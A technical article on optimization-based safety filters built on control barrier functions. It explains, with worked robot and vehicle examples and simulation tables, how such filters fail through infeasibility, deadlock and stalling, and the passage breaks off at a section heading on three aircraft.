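# Infeasibility, deadlock and stalling in optimization-based safety filters

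## How an optimization-based safety filter works, and three ways it can fail

A safety filter is a module that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. The controller may be a hand-written feedback law, a human pilot or a neural network. At every time step it proposes an action, called the nominal action. The filter compares this action with a mathematical description of safety and, if the two conflict, substitutes a nearby action that is safe. The action the machine carries out is called the executed action. An optimization-based filter finds the substitute by solving a new, small optimization problem at each step.

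Engineers use such filters because they can put one behind a controller that nobody knows how to verify. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor, which evaluates proposed commands, and an intervention mechanism, which replaces the unsafe ones. Some filters project the command onto the nearest safe action, predictive filters check whether it still leaves a feasible backup trajectory, and switching schemes hand control to a separate safety controller. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) applies a filter to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues flew a related filter on a modified F-16 in fourteen test scenarios. It kept the aircraft within every limit on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to exceed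 them. Their filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre without solving an optimization problem, though they note that filters of this mathematical family usually solve one.

An optimization-based safety filter can fail in three ways. Its optimization problem may have no solution (infeasibility). The solution may hold a robot in place before it reaches its goal (deadlock). A policy trained with the filter active may stop proposing actions that would reach the goal (stalling).

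### The model and the safe set

The theory starts from a control-affine model of the machine:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, for instance positions and velocities, and ẋ is its rate of change. The action u comes from U, the set of actions that the motor limits allow. The drift f(x) is the rate of change when u is zero, and g(x) describes how the action changes that rate. "Affine" means that, at a fixed state, ẋ is a constant plus a linear function of u, however complicated f and g are.

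A function h defines the safe set, which contains every state x with h(x) ≥ 0. The states with h(x) = 0 form its boundary. For a robot near an obstacle, h might be the distance to the obstacle's surface minus a margin. Control theorists call a controller safe if it makes the safe set forward invariant, which means that every trajectory that starts in the set stays there for all later time.

The definition does not require progress toward a goal. Safety requires that bad things never happen, while liveness requires that good things eventually happen. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this distinction to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. A robot that stops forever one metre from its charging station can still satisfy the safety requirement.

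### The barrier condition

In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a set is invariant exactly when, at every point of its boundary, h is not decreasing (given a smooth h whose gradient does not vanish there). This settles what must happen at the edge but gives a controller no guidance on the way there. Some later methods required h never to decrease anywhere, which is far too strict, since a robot three metres from a wall could then never come closer than three metres. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a condition that relaxes with distance from the edge, and demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. In the form now usual, h is a control barrier function (CBF) if at every state some allowed action u satisfies

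∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate of change of h along the motion, and the positive number α is the barrier gain. (The general theory allows any strictly increasing function that passes through the origin in place of multiplication by α.) Deep inside the safe set h is large, so the condition lets h fall quickly. At the boundary the right side is zero, and the condition reduces to Nagumo's. Outside the set the right side is positive, so h has to rise, and a robot that noise has pushed out of the set moves back toward it.

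This yields safety because, if h never falls faster than αh, then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which stays positive. The theorem of Ames and colleagues further requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary and that the controller vary continuously with the state. They also prove a converse. If some controller can keep a closed and bounded safe set invariant, then h satisfies the condition for some choice of the increasing function, though not necessarily for the gain an engineer has picked.

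The safety guarantee requires that "some allowed action" exist. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, uses the term "candidate CBF" for a function that nobody has checked against the true input limits, and finds that published safety claims often rest on one.

### The program, and a robot in front of a wall

Because the model is affine in u, the barrier condition is a linear inequality in u. The filter can therefore look for the closest safe action by solving

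minimize ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x) and u in U

This is a quadratic program because it minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints, including the limits on each motor. Standard software solves such programs quickly. Control engineers call this one the CBF-QP. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, describe the usual routine, in which the computer treats the state as fixed at its value at the start of a control interval, solves the program, holds the resulting action until the interval ends, and repeats.

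With a single constraint and no input limits, the filtered action can be computed from a formula, without a solver. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. Let η be the margin by which the nominal action satisfies the barrier condition. The filter leaves the action unchanged if η is zero or positive, and otherwise adds the smallest correction that brings the margin up to zero. For the plain squared distance used here, that correction points along g(x)ᵀ∇h(x), the direction in action space that raises h fastest.

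A robot on a line shows the mechanism in full. Its position p is its distance in metres from a wall at p = 0, and its motors set its velocity directly, so ṗ = u. The natural choice is h = p. Then the rate of change of h is simply u, and the barrier condition reads

u ≥ −αp

Suppose α = 1, the robot is at p = 0.5, and the controller proposes a velocity of −2, straight at the wall. The condition allows any velocity from −0.5 upwards, so the filter executes −0.5, the allowed velocity closest to −2. As the robot advances, p shrinks and the limit tightens. The position follows p(t) = 0.5e^(−t), so the robot keeps approaching the wall without ever touching it or stopping. It is 18 centimetres from the wall after one second and about 3 millimetres away after five, when it is moving at 3 millimetres per second.

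| Distance p (m) | Velocity limit, α = 1 | Executed velocity, α = 1 | Executed velocity, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) simulates nearly the same set-up, and its plot of velocity against position has two straight pieces, one with the slope of the original controller and one with the slope of the barrier gain. The table also shows that with a gain of α = 4 the robot keeps its full speed until half a metre from the wall and then brakes hard, while with α = 1 it starts to slow at two metres.

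Late braking is harmless for this robot because zero velocity always satisfies u ≥ −αp. Kim calls such systems passively safe, since they stay where they are when they do nothing, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from experiments on them. Kim simulated a velocity-controlled robot among ten fixed obstacles, with 100 trials per setting, and found no collisions or unsolvable programs at any gain from 1 to 5. A naive rule that checked only the next time step did equally well.

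### Machines with inertia

Most machines take forces or accelerations as input. If the motors of the robot in front of the wall set its acceleration instead of its velocity, then ṗ = v and v̇ = u. The rate of change of h = p is now v, which does not contain u, so the barrier condition places no constraint on the action. Xiao and Belta encounter the same problem in cruise control, where the rate of change of the gap to the car ahead depends on speed, but the driver controls acceleration. The relative degree of h is the number of times h must be differentiated before u appears. It is one for the velocity-controlled robot and two for the acceleration-controlled robot.

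Their remedy, the high-order CBF, builds a chain of functions. The first link is ψ₁ = ḣ + α₁h, and the filter then enforces the barrier condition on ψ₁ in place of h, that is, ψ̇₁ + α₂ψ₁ ≥ 0. A higher relative degree needs a longer chain. For the wall, ψ₁ = v + α₁p, and the constraint on the action becomes

u ≥ −(α₁ + α₂)v − α₁α₂p

With both gains at 1, a robot half a metre from the wall and approaching at 0.4 metres per second has to brake at 0.3 metres per second squared or more.

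The guarantee is now narrower, covering only states where h and ψ₁ are both non-negative. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) carries the same restriction over to a more general setting. For the wall, ψ₁ ≥ 0 means v ≥ −α₁p, which is the same velocity limit as before, except that it now applies to the robot's current state. At p = 0.5 and v = −2, the robot has not hit anything, but with α₁ = 1 it is outside the protected set. Raising α₁ to 4 brings it just inside, but the constraint then requires braking at 8 metres per second squared. The motors may not be able to brake that hard, and changing the gain does not change their limits.

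### Where the goal comes in

So far, the goal has entered the program only through the nominal action. One way to include it directly is with a control Lyapunov function (CLF), a function V that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and that some allowed action can always make fall at a sufficient rate, V̇ ≤ −γV with γ positive. If the controller always picks such an action, the machine converges to the goal. Ames and colleagues combine the CLF condition with the safety condition in one quadratic program. Because the two can conflict, they add a relaxation variable to the CLF condition and penalize it in the objective, so safety stays a hard constraint while progress toward the goal does not. Even when the CLF condition isn't relaxed, a CLF is a poor guide around obstacles. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (Xue and Figueroa, 2026) points out that a robot may have to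 move away from its goal for a while to get past something, and a function that measures distance to the goal then has to rise.

In other systems, a learned policy encodes the goal. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions, by letting it act and giving each step a numerical reward. Training aims to maximize the expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state, and then shift the policy towards actions with higher estimates. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) was an early paper to place a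 CBF filter after a policy that was still learning, on a simulated pendulum and a car-following task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The training algorithm can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the filter influences learning only through its effects, or as the last layer of the policy, so that the learning signal passes back through the optimization problem.

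### Telling the failures apart

When a robot stops short of its goal, three questions help to find out why. Does the program have a solution at the current state? Does that solution move the robot towards its goal? Does the policy still output actions that would move it there?

For the velocity-controlled robot and a fixed wall, the answer to the first question is always yes. It can be no if the wall advances on the robot at 3 metres per second and the robot's top speed is 2 metres per second. At a gap of half a metre with α = 1, the barrier condition requires the robot to retreat at 2.5 metres per second or faster. No allowed action does that, so the program is infeasible. *FAITH* (2026) notes that the projection then "does not define a least-harm action", so what the robot does depends on a separately written fallback. If the fallback is zero velocity, the robot stands still and the wall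 reaches it in a sixth of a second.

Deadlock can occur without such pressure. Suppose a robot moves in a plane, with a fixed wall of finite length between it and its goal, and its nominal velocity points straight at the wall. The program has a solution at every step, but the filter only reduces the component of velocity towards the wall, and there is no sideways component to carry the robot round the end. Xue and Figueroa prove for velocity-controlled robots that if the nominal velocity stays exactly opposed to the gradient of h, the executed velocity shrinks to zero at the boundary, just as it does on the line. In *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) define deadlock as the program returning zero when the nominal action is not zero. They show three small wheeled robots blocking one another in this way until a person intervenes. They also describe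 deadlocked robots as stalling, though the robots' nominal actions still point at their goals.

Xue and Figueroa distinguish between these two kinds of stop. One occurs when the nominal control conflicts with a safety constraint, the other when the program becomes unsolvable under the actuation limits, for instance among moving obstacles. They study only the first. Their name for it, "geometric infeasibility", can mislead because the program has a solution throughout. They also describe robots that keep moving along an obstacle forever without getting past it, which is a form of livelock. The second question therefore has to concern progress over time, because a single step away from the goal may be part of a good detour.

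Stalling originates in training. At p = 0.5 with α = 1, nominal velocities of −0.6, −2 and −5 all become −0.5. They produce the same motion and reward, so the learning algorithm has no basis for choosing among them. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. *CBF-RL* (2025) also attributes conservative behaviour to policies that have no information about the filter. A policy may propose zero velocity even where a safe route to the goal exists. This need not happen if the filter is perfect, meaning that it changes an action only when that action would immediately leave the largest safe set. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), training behind such a filter still leads to the best safe policy. The wall filter with α = 1 is not perfect in this sense, because it cuts a velocity of −2 at half a metre, although a robot that can stop at once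 could safely keep that speed for most of the remaining distance.

The three robots look the same from the outside, but a log of the solver's status, the nominal action and the executed action usually distinguishes them. Infeasibility appears in the solver's status. In deadlock, the nominal velocity is, say, −2 and the executed velocity is close to zero. In the simplest case of stalling, both are zero and the filter changes nothing, so ranking policies by how rarely the filter intervenes would put the stalled one first. Switching off the filter in simulation also helps distinguish deadlock from stalling, because the deadlocked robot then drives into the wall while the stalled one stays still. A policy trained with the filter on is harder to classify if it keeps pushing towards the wall because no other behaviour earned more reward. Its log matches deadlock, but the cause may lie in its training.

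## Infeasibility from limited actuation

Unlike the velocity-controlled robot, a vehicle with momentum cannot stop instantly. If the barrier condition requires more braking than the vehicle can produce, the CBF-QP is infeasible.

### Candidate and valid barrier functions

The safety theorem for CBFs concerns the actions that satisfy both the barrier condition and the motor limits at a state x:

K(x) = { u in U : ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x) }

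The theorem requires a controller that picks its action from K(x) at every state x in the safe set. If K(x) is empty at even one of these states, no such controller exists, so the theorem is still true but applies to no controller.

Kim illustrates the problem with a deliberately empty theorem, which assumes that some controller keeps the system safe from every starting state and concludes that the system under this controller is safe. Kim argues that a published CBF guarantee reduces to the same tautology when nobody has checked that K(x) contains an action. A candidate CBF is any continuously differentiable h that is non-negative only at states where the machine is not currently violating a safety constraint, for example by touching an obstacle. A valid CBF is a candidate for which K(x) is non-empty at every state of the claimed safe set, under the real motor limits. Distance to an obstacle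 is an obvious candidate, but it is usually not valid for a machine with inertia.

*Braking within Barriers* (2025), which deals with vehicles with limited inputs, calls h merely a constraint function until it has been checked. The CBF-QP is feasible if h is a valid CBF, but finding a valid h is hard when the inputs have limits. If the check ignores the limits, the condition is much easier to satisfy, but the resulting controller may command forces that the motors cannot produce. Some papers state that their guarantees depend on feasibility. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (Dorsey, Garg and Goel, 2026) combines safety and convergence conditions for a machine with unknown parameters, and says that its guarantees hold "whenever the quadratic program is feasible".

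In cruise control, a candidate barrier function that seems cautious can fail. Mesbah, Pourtakdoust and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems*, consider a car that must stay at least τv behind the car ahead, where v is the following car's speed and τ is a fixed time. The natural candidate is h = z − τv, where z is the gap between the cars. Because h depends on speed, the braking force appears in its first derivative, so no high-order chain is needed.

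Suppose τ is 2 seconds and the car reaches the minimum distance while closing on the car ahead at 15 metres per second. To stop h from falling, 2 times the deceleration has to be at least 15, so the car must brake at 7.5 metres per second squared or more. If it can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, K(x) is empty at that state. The car has stayed inside the "safe" set up to this point, but it is going too fast for the distance it has left.

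### The states from which a vehicle can still stop

For a vehicle facing a wall, the exact limit follows from school physics. Let p be the distance to the wall, v the velocity (negative when approaching) and u the acceleration, with |u| ≤ u_max. Under full braking, the vehicle stops after |v|/u_max seconds and covers v²/(2u_max) metres on the way. Any weaker braking leaves it faster at every later moment and takes it further. So an approaching vehicle can avoid the wall if and only if

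p ≥ v²/(2u_max)

This inequality, together with p ≥ 0 for a vehicle that is standing still or moving away, describes the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some allowed sequence of actions avoids violation forever. With u_max = 5 metres per second squared, a vehicle approaching at 5 metres per second needs 2.5 metres to stop. This distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 10 metres per second the vehicle needs 10 metres.

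The kernel is smaller than the set p ≥ 0, and no controller can make them equal. Kim's example is a vehicle that starts at the wall and moves towards it at the speed of light. The vehicle initially satisfies p ≥ 0, so a proof that merely assumes a safe controller would cover it too. The argument also holds at walking pace, since any vehicle at p = 0 with negative velocity is through the wall a moment later.

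The kernel is invariant under full braking. The margin m = p − v²/(2u_max) changes at the rate v(1 − u/u_max), which is zero when u = u_max, so a vehicle at the edge of the kernel stays at the edge until it stops at the wall. Full braking therefore always satisfies the barrier condition, whatever the gain, which makes m a valid barrier function for an approaching vehicle.

Mesbah and colleagues describe the same repair for cruise control, where the designer subtracts from h the distance the car loses while braking to the speed of the car ahead. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds a braking distance into the barrier for a vehicle moving in a plane, and sets it to zero when the vehicle and obstacle are moving apart. Machines with more complicated dynamics often have no such formula. Numerical methods can compute the kernel when the state has few dimensions,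 but Kim notes that in higher dimensions engineers often start from a heuristic candidate and tune the rest.

### A program with no solution while the vehicle can still stop

The most common thing to tune is the barrier gain. With the high-order CBF for the wall and two equal gains α, the constraint on an approaching vehicle is

u ≥ 2α|v| − α²p

Suppose the vehicle cruises towards the wall at speed v₀ and its controller proposes to keep that speed, so the nominal acceleration is zero. Far from the wall the right side is negative and the filter changes nothing. The constraint first binds when the right side reaches zero, at p = 2v₀/α. From then on the filter executes exactly the required braking, and the motion obeys

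p̈ + 2αṗ + α²p = 0

This is the equation of a critically damped spring, the kind that returns to rest without overshooting. With time t counted from the start of braking, the solution is

p(t) = v₀(2/α + t)e^(−αt), and the braking is u(t) = v₀α²t e^(−αt)

The braking starts at zero, peaks at αv₀/e (where e ≈ 2.718) at t = 1/α, and then fades. The program stays feasible on this approach if the peak does not exceed u_max, that is, if α ≤ e·u_max/v₀. For v₀ = 5 and u_max = 5, the largest such gain is about 2.72.

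| Gain α | Distance at which braking starts (m) | Peak braking required (m/s²) | Outcome with a limit of 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.84 | Feasible throughout |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.68 | Feasible throughout |
| 3 | 3.33 | 5.52 | Infeasible at 2.35 m, where the vehicle can still stop |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7.36 | Infeasible at 2.06 m, where it is too late to stop |
| 5 | 2.0 | 9.20 | Too late to stop before the filter first acts |

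At α = 3, the required braking reaches the brakes' limit of 5 metres per second squared about 0.21 seconds after the filter starts to act. The vehicle is then 2.35 metres from the wall and moving at 4.36 metres per second. Full braking from this state would stop it in 1.90 metres, 45 centimetres short of the wall, and the filter is already braking almost exactly that hard. An instant later, however, the constraint requires slightly more braking than the vehicle can deliver, and the program has no solution.

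The program is infeasible even though a safe action exists, because the barrier condition is stricter than safety requires. The condition makes the vehicle slow down on a particular schedule rather than only stop in time, and at this gain the schedule leaves too much of the braking for late in the approach. The state at which the program fails lies within the set that the high-order CBF is meant to protect, since p and ψ₁ = v + αp are both positive, with ψ₁ at about 2.7. The function is therefore only a candidate high-order CBF for this gain and these brakes.

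The opposite mismatch occurs at α = 5. A vehicle 2 metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per second needs 2.5 metres to stop, so a collision is certain. But the right side of the constraint is zero there, so the program has a solution and the filter applies the nominal action without braking. Feasibility at every step so far therefore does not guarantee that the vehicle can still stop.

### How low the gain has to be, and what it costs

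The bound α ≤ e·u_max/v₀ covers only a vehicle that arrives from far away at constant speed. A valid CBF has to leave an allowed action at every state of the protected set, including states that this vehicle never visits. For a given speed, the worst such state lies on the edge of the set, where p = |v|/α, and there the constraint requires braking of α|v|. If the designer caps the speed at v_max, the program is feasible throughout the protected set exactly when

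α·v_max ≤ u_max

With both limits at 5, that allows a gain of at most 1. A gain of 2 passes the cruising test in the table, but a vehicle that starts 2.5 metres from the wall at 5 metres per second would have to brake at 10. This state is on the edge of both the protected set and the viability kernel, so full braking would be just enough to save the vehicle. Without a cap on speed, no positive gain makes the program feasible everywhere. Kim therefore lists the domain, the states for which the designer claims safety, as an ingredient of a CBF along with the function and the gain. Tuning can't change two of the ingredients, the dynamics and the motor limits.

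A low gain makes the vehicle slow down earlier than necessary. At α = 1 it begins to brake 10 metres from the wall, four times the distance it needs, and never uses much more than a third of its braking power. It then takes about 4.1 seconds to come within half a metre of the wall, compared with about 2.6 seconds at α = 2. Kim describes robots with low gains that stay away from obstacles even when approaching them would be safe. Low gains can also affect route planning, because a planner that discards every path violating the barrier condition may report that no route exists even though there is a collision-free path.

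The gain therefore sets a tradeoff between speed near obstacles and feasibility, and the right value depends on the vehicle's top speed and how hard it can brake. Cargo lowers u_max, so a gain tuned on an empty vehicle may not keep the filter feasible once the vehicle is loaded.

### What happened in simulation

Kim tested the trade-off by running the ten-obstacle trials with a simulated robot that has inertia, in a 10 by 10 metre area with randomly placed obstacles. The acceleration limit was 5 metres per second squared. Kim varied the top speed from 1 to 5 metres per second and the two gains, kept equal, from 1 to 5, again with 100 trials for each combination. The table gives the percentage of trials recorded as collisions, followed by the percentage recorded as infeasible, for three of the five top speeds.

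| Gains α₁ = α₂ | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 33 / 4 | 30 / 5 |
| 4 | 17 / 0 | 68 / 4 | 60 / 8 |
| 5 | 50 / 1 | 82 / 2 | 74 / 7 |

Gains of 1 and 2 produced no failures at any speed. Higher gains led to collisions in up to 82 percent of trials and to infeasibility in up to 8 percent. Higher gains were also worse in the wall example, but that example does not predict these failure rates. At a gain of 5 and a top speed of 1 metre per second, a robot approaching a single wall never needs more than 1.84 metres per second squared of braking, yet half of Kim's trials with these settings ended in a collision. A wall is evidently easier to handle than a field of ten round obstacles, which a robot can meet at an angle or one shortly after another.

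It is also odd that collisions far outnumber infeasible trials. If a robot hits an obstacle because its brakes are too weak for the barrier condition, the program should become infeasible before the collision. Kim's discussion of the results does not explain the difference. The paper refers readers to *safe_control*, Kim's open-source Python library, for its code. A version from mid-2025, which may differ from the one used in the trials, ends a run at the first step where the solver fails or the robot overlaps an obstacle. It labels the run "Collision" if there is an overlap and "Infeasible" otherwise. Under this rule, the program would have had a solution at every step before contact in any run labeled "Collision".

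Kim's results for a second, naive filter suggest that the trials did not follow this rule. The naive filter only requires the robot to be clear of obstacles two time steps ahead, which is 0.02 seconds. Its collision rates were between 87 and 93 percent, and its infeasibility rate was 0 percent at every speed. In 0.02 seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 2 centimetres, and full braking shortens that by at most a millimetre. Before a robot driving straight at an obstacle hits it, there should therefore be at least one step at which no allowed action meets the naive filter's requirement.

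A rate of zero is hard to explain unless Kim's simulation either continued after the program failed and counted the resulting crash as a collision, or imposed the acceleration limit outside the program. If the first explanation is correct, the infeasibility percentages in the table are a lower bound on how often the program failed, and many of the collisions may have begun with an infeasible program.

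A robot can also collide while the program remains solvable. The mid-2025 version of *safe_control* gives the CBF-QP a constraint for the nearest obstacle only, so a robot can speed up towards a second obstacle before the filter includes it. Suppose the filter first includes a wall when the robot is 20 centimetres away and approaching at 1 metre per second, with α = 3. The robot is already outside the protected set, because ψ₁ = −1 + 3 × 0.2 is negative. The constraint requires braking at 4.2 metres per second squared, which the motors can deliver, and the required braking decreases from then on. The robot still hits the wall after half a second, at 9 centimetres per second, although full braking would have stopped it within 10 centimetres.

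This mechanism cannot explain the whole pattern. At α = 1 the same robot would hit the wall sooner and harder, yet Kim's low-gain trials had no collisions. Low gains may have kept the robots out of this situation by slowing them near the obstacles that the filter did consider. Filters that consider several obstacles at once avoid this problem, but their constraints may conflict.

### Why robots without inertia are a weak test

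Kim's velocity-controlled robot had no failures. A three-link arm that took joint velocities as commands also had none at any gain, even with the kind of naive filter that failed in about nine out of ten trials on the robot with inertia.

Both machines have zero drift, so when the obstacles are fixed, K(x) contains the zero action at every state in the safe set, for any h and any positive gain. A trial on such a model therefore cannot show whether the gain, h or the domain is a bad choice for a machine that has to brake. It can still test other things, such as whether the robot reaches its goal.

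Kim finds a recurring pattern in published work. A paper states its theory for general control-affine systems, uses squared distance to an obstacle as the barrier, runs a CBF-QP and concludes that the system is safe, but its experiments model the robot as velocity-controlled. For a real arm, this model is an approximation because the arm has mass and a fast inner controller turns the commanded velocities into torques. The approximation is good as long as the inner controller tracks the commands closely. If the filter commands a sudden stop that the joint motors can't carry out, the arm overshoots even though the QP was feasible for the model.

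Even for machines with inertia, a set of trials without collisions is limited evidence that the tuning is valid. Kim notes that demonstrations typically rely on 10 to 100 runs, and that the absence of collisions does not prove the tuning valid. Zero failures in 100 independent runs is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. The results also depend on the starting states. For the wall, a gain of 2 with a top speed of 5 metres per second is not valid over the whole protected set, but a simulation in which every vehicle starts far away and at rest would never show this.

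## Infeasibility from conflicting constraints

A filter for a robot among several obstacles needs a barrier condition for each obstacle, and a filter for a team of robots needs one for each pair that comes close together. A robot may be able to satisfy each condition separately but have no action that satisfies them all at once.

### Half-planes in the space of actions

If a vehicle's action consists of a forward acceleration u₁ and a sideways acceleration u₂, each between −1 and 1, the allowed actions form a square centered at zero in the (u₁, u₂) plane. A barrier condition has the form a · u ≥ b, where the vector a and the number b depend on the state. At a fixed state, it permits only the actions on one side of a straight line. A second obstacle adds a second line. The CBF-QP selects an action from the part of the square on the permitted side of every line, and it is infeasible if no such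 action exists.

Without input limits, two conditions can conflict only if their lines are parallel, because lines that cross always leave a wedge of permitted actions. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, give a rule for any number of conditions, which conflict exactly when some non-negative weights make the weighted sum of the vectors a zero and the weighted sum of the numbers b positive. "Accelerate left by at least 1" and "accelerate right by at least 1" conflict by this rule, with equal weights. "Stay above 100 metres" and "stay below 200 metres" do not conflict if the two conditions use the same gains. Cohen and colleagues prove the same for upper and lower limits on several quantities at once, provided the inputs are unlimited and can steer each quantity independently.

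With input limits, the lines may cross outside the square. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure how close a filter is to infeasibility. For each allowed action u, they find the smallest surplus a · u − b among the conditions. The largest of these values over all allowed actions is the joint-feasibility margin, which is negative exactly when the program is infeasible. The same calculation gives each condition a weight, and the weights show which conditions cause the conflict.

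### Two walls that meet in a corner

Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, give an example with only two constraints. In one version, two walls meet at a right angle, and the vehicle is a quarter of a metre from the tip of the corner, driving straight into it at 1 metre per second. Its acceleration limits are the square described above, with u₂ positive to the left.

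Each wall has its own barrier function, based on the distance that the vehicle needs to stop before that wall. At this state, the two barrier conditions are

u₁ + u₂ ≤ −2 (left wall) and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2 (right wall)

The only allowed action that satisfies the first condition is (−1, −1), full braking combined with full acceleration to the right. The only one that satisfies the second is (−1, 1), full braking combined with full acceleration to the left. Adding the two conditions gives u₁ ≤ −2, which requires at least twice the vehicle's maximum braking.

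No other filter could prevent a collision here. If the vehicle brakes in a straight line at 1 metre per second squared, it needs half a metre to stop, but it reaches the tip after 0.29 seconds, still moving at 0.71 metres per second. With either wall alone, it would be barely safe, because braking and swerving together would accelerate it at about 1.41 metres per second squared directly away from that wall, stopping its approach just as it touched. The state therefore belongs to the viability kernel for each wall separately, but not to the kernel for both.

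### Why valid safe sets do not simply combine

A valid CBF for the left or right wall ensures that some allowed action protects the vehicle from that wall, but there may be no allowed action that protects it from both. The intersection of the two safe sets can therefore contain states that the vehicle cannot leave safely, and a program that enforces both conditions is infeasible there.

Merging the barrier functions does not by itself remove these states. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) encodes several requirements in a single CBF, so the program has only one barrier condition. But Cohen and colleagues note that early methods of this kind did not establish whether the original conditions were compatible. In the corner, the smaller of the two barrier functions is only a candidate CBF, because it is still non-negative at the state above, where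 no action helps.

Breeden and Panagou instead design each barrier for weaker motors than the vehicle has. For the corner, a designer can assume that |u₁| + |u₂| may not exceed 1, which shrinks the square to a diamond inside it. Both barriers then require the vehicle to brake earlier. At 1 metre per second, it reaches the edge of the protected set half a metre from the tip, where the conditions are u₁ + u₂ ≤ −1 and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −1. Straight braking, (−1, 0), satisfies both. However, when only one wall is nearby, the vehicle keeps twice the stopping distance it needs.

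This works only if accelerating away from one wall does not push the vehicle towards the other. Breeden and Panagou call such barriers non-interfering and test for this by checking that the vectors a of every pair of conditions have a non-negative dot product. Walls that meet at a right angle or wider pass the test. In a sharper corner, moving directly away from the left wall brings the vehicle closer to the right one, and the reduced limits are no longer enough.

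For such cases they give an algorithm that searches the states where two or more barriers are at zero, finds those where no single action works for all of those barriers, and adds a new barrier to exclude them, repeating until no such states are left. In a sharp corner, a suitable extra barrier is a virtual wall through the tip, at right angles to the vehicle's path. They also applied the algorithm to a rotating body with a sensitive instrument that must not point in either of two directions. It found two clusters of states with conflicts and added a barrier for each. The result is safe if the algorithm finishes, but they do not prove that it always finishes.

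Engineers can check an existing set of barriers for conflicts before using it. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2022) covers the safe set with small cells and computes a joint margin, much like that of Yang and He, at the centre of each. A bound on how quickly the conditions change with the state determines how far around the centre a positive margin remains valid. If that region does not fill the cell, the method divides the rest into smaller cells. A negative margin proves that the barriers conflict. The method always finishes if the barriers are compatible with some margin to spare, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

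### How suddenly a conflict can appear

A filter may have a large margin shortly before its program fails. Yang and He simulated a drone that had to stay within 500 metres of two radio stations while flying away from both at about 20 metres per second. It could accelerate by at most 2 metres per second squared along each axis. The joint-feasibility margin was 12 metres per second squared, so the filter let the drone speed up, as the nominal action specified. Half a second later the margin had fallen to −0.19 and the program was infeasible.

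The conflict has the same form as the one in the corner. At the later state, the drone must accelerate towards each station at 2.14 metres per second squared. Braking straight back gives only 1.95 towards each. A swerve adds up to 0.43 towards one station, which would be enough for that station alone, but it reduces the acceleration towards the other by the same amount.

Yang and He's controller predicts the margin one step ahead and chooses a more cautious nominal action if needed. In this test it kept the next margin at 1.46. That only postponed the failure, because the drone needed about 105 metres to stop and had 51 metres left at the start.

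They obtained a stronger result with four drones that had to extend a chain of radio links towards a ship. With the plain filter, the program became infeasible in all 20 runs, within two seconds of having a margin of at least 14. At that point, the critical link was 825 to 832 metres long, below its limit of 850 metres. With the look-ahead controller, all 20 runs succeeded. The runs tested nearly the same scenario, because the starting positions varied by at most 2 metres along each axis. When the ship was 10 percent closer, both controllers completed every run.

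### Leaky corners

The same problem has another name in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the viability kernel on a grid by working backwards from the unsafe states. Because the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, specialists often split a system into smaller subsystems and recombine the results.

*Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) shows that when a failure requires danger in two subsystems at once, staying safe in either one is enough. For example, two aircraft collide only if they lose both vertical and horizontal separation, so they only need to keep one. With two walls, hitting either one is a failure, so the vehicle must avoid both with the same action. The recombined safe set may then be too large, meaning that it includes states that are not safe.

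He, Mariappan and colleagues (2025) call this the "leaking corner issue" in *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*. They derive a condition that every affected state must meet and use it to recompute the values locally. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) use "leaky corner" for the states that are safe for every pair of vehicles but not for the group.

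### Three aircraft, each pair safe

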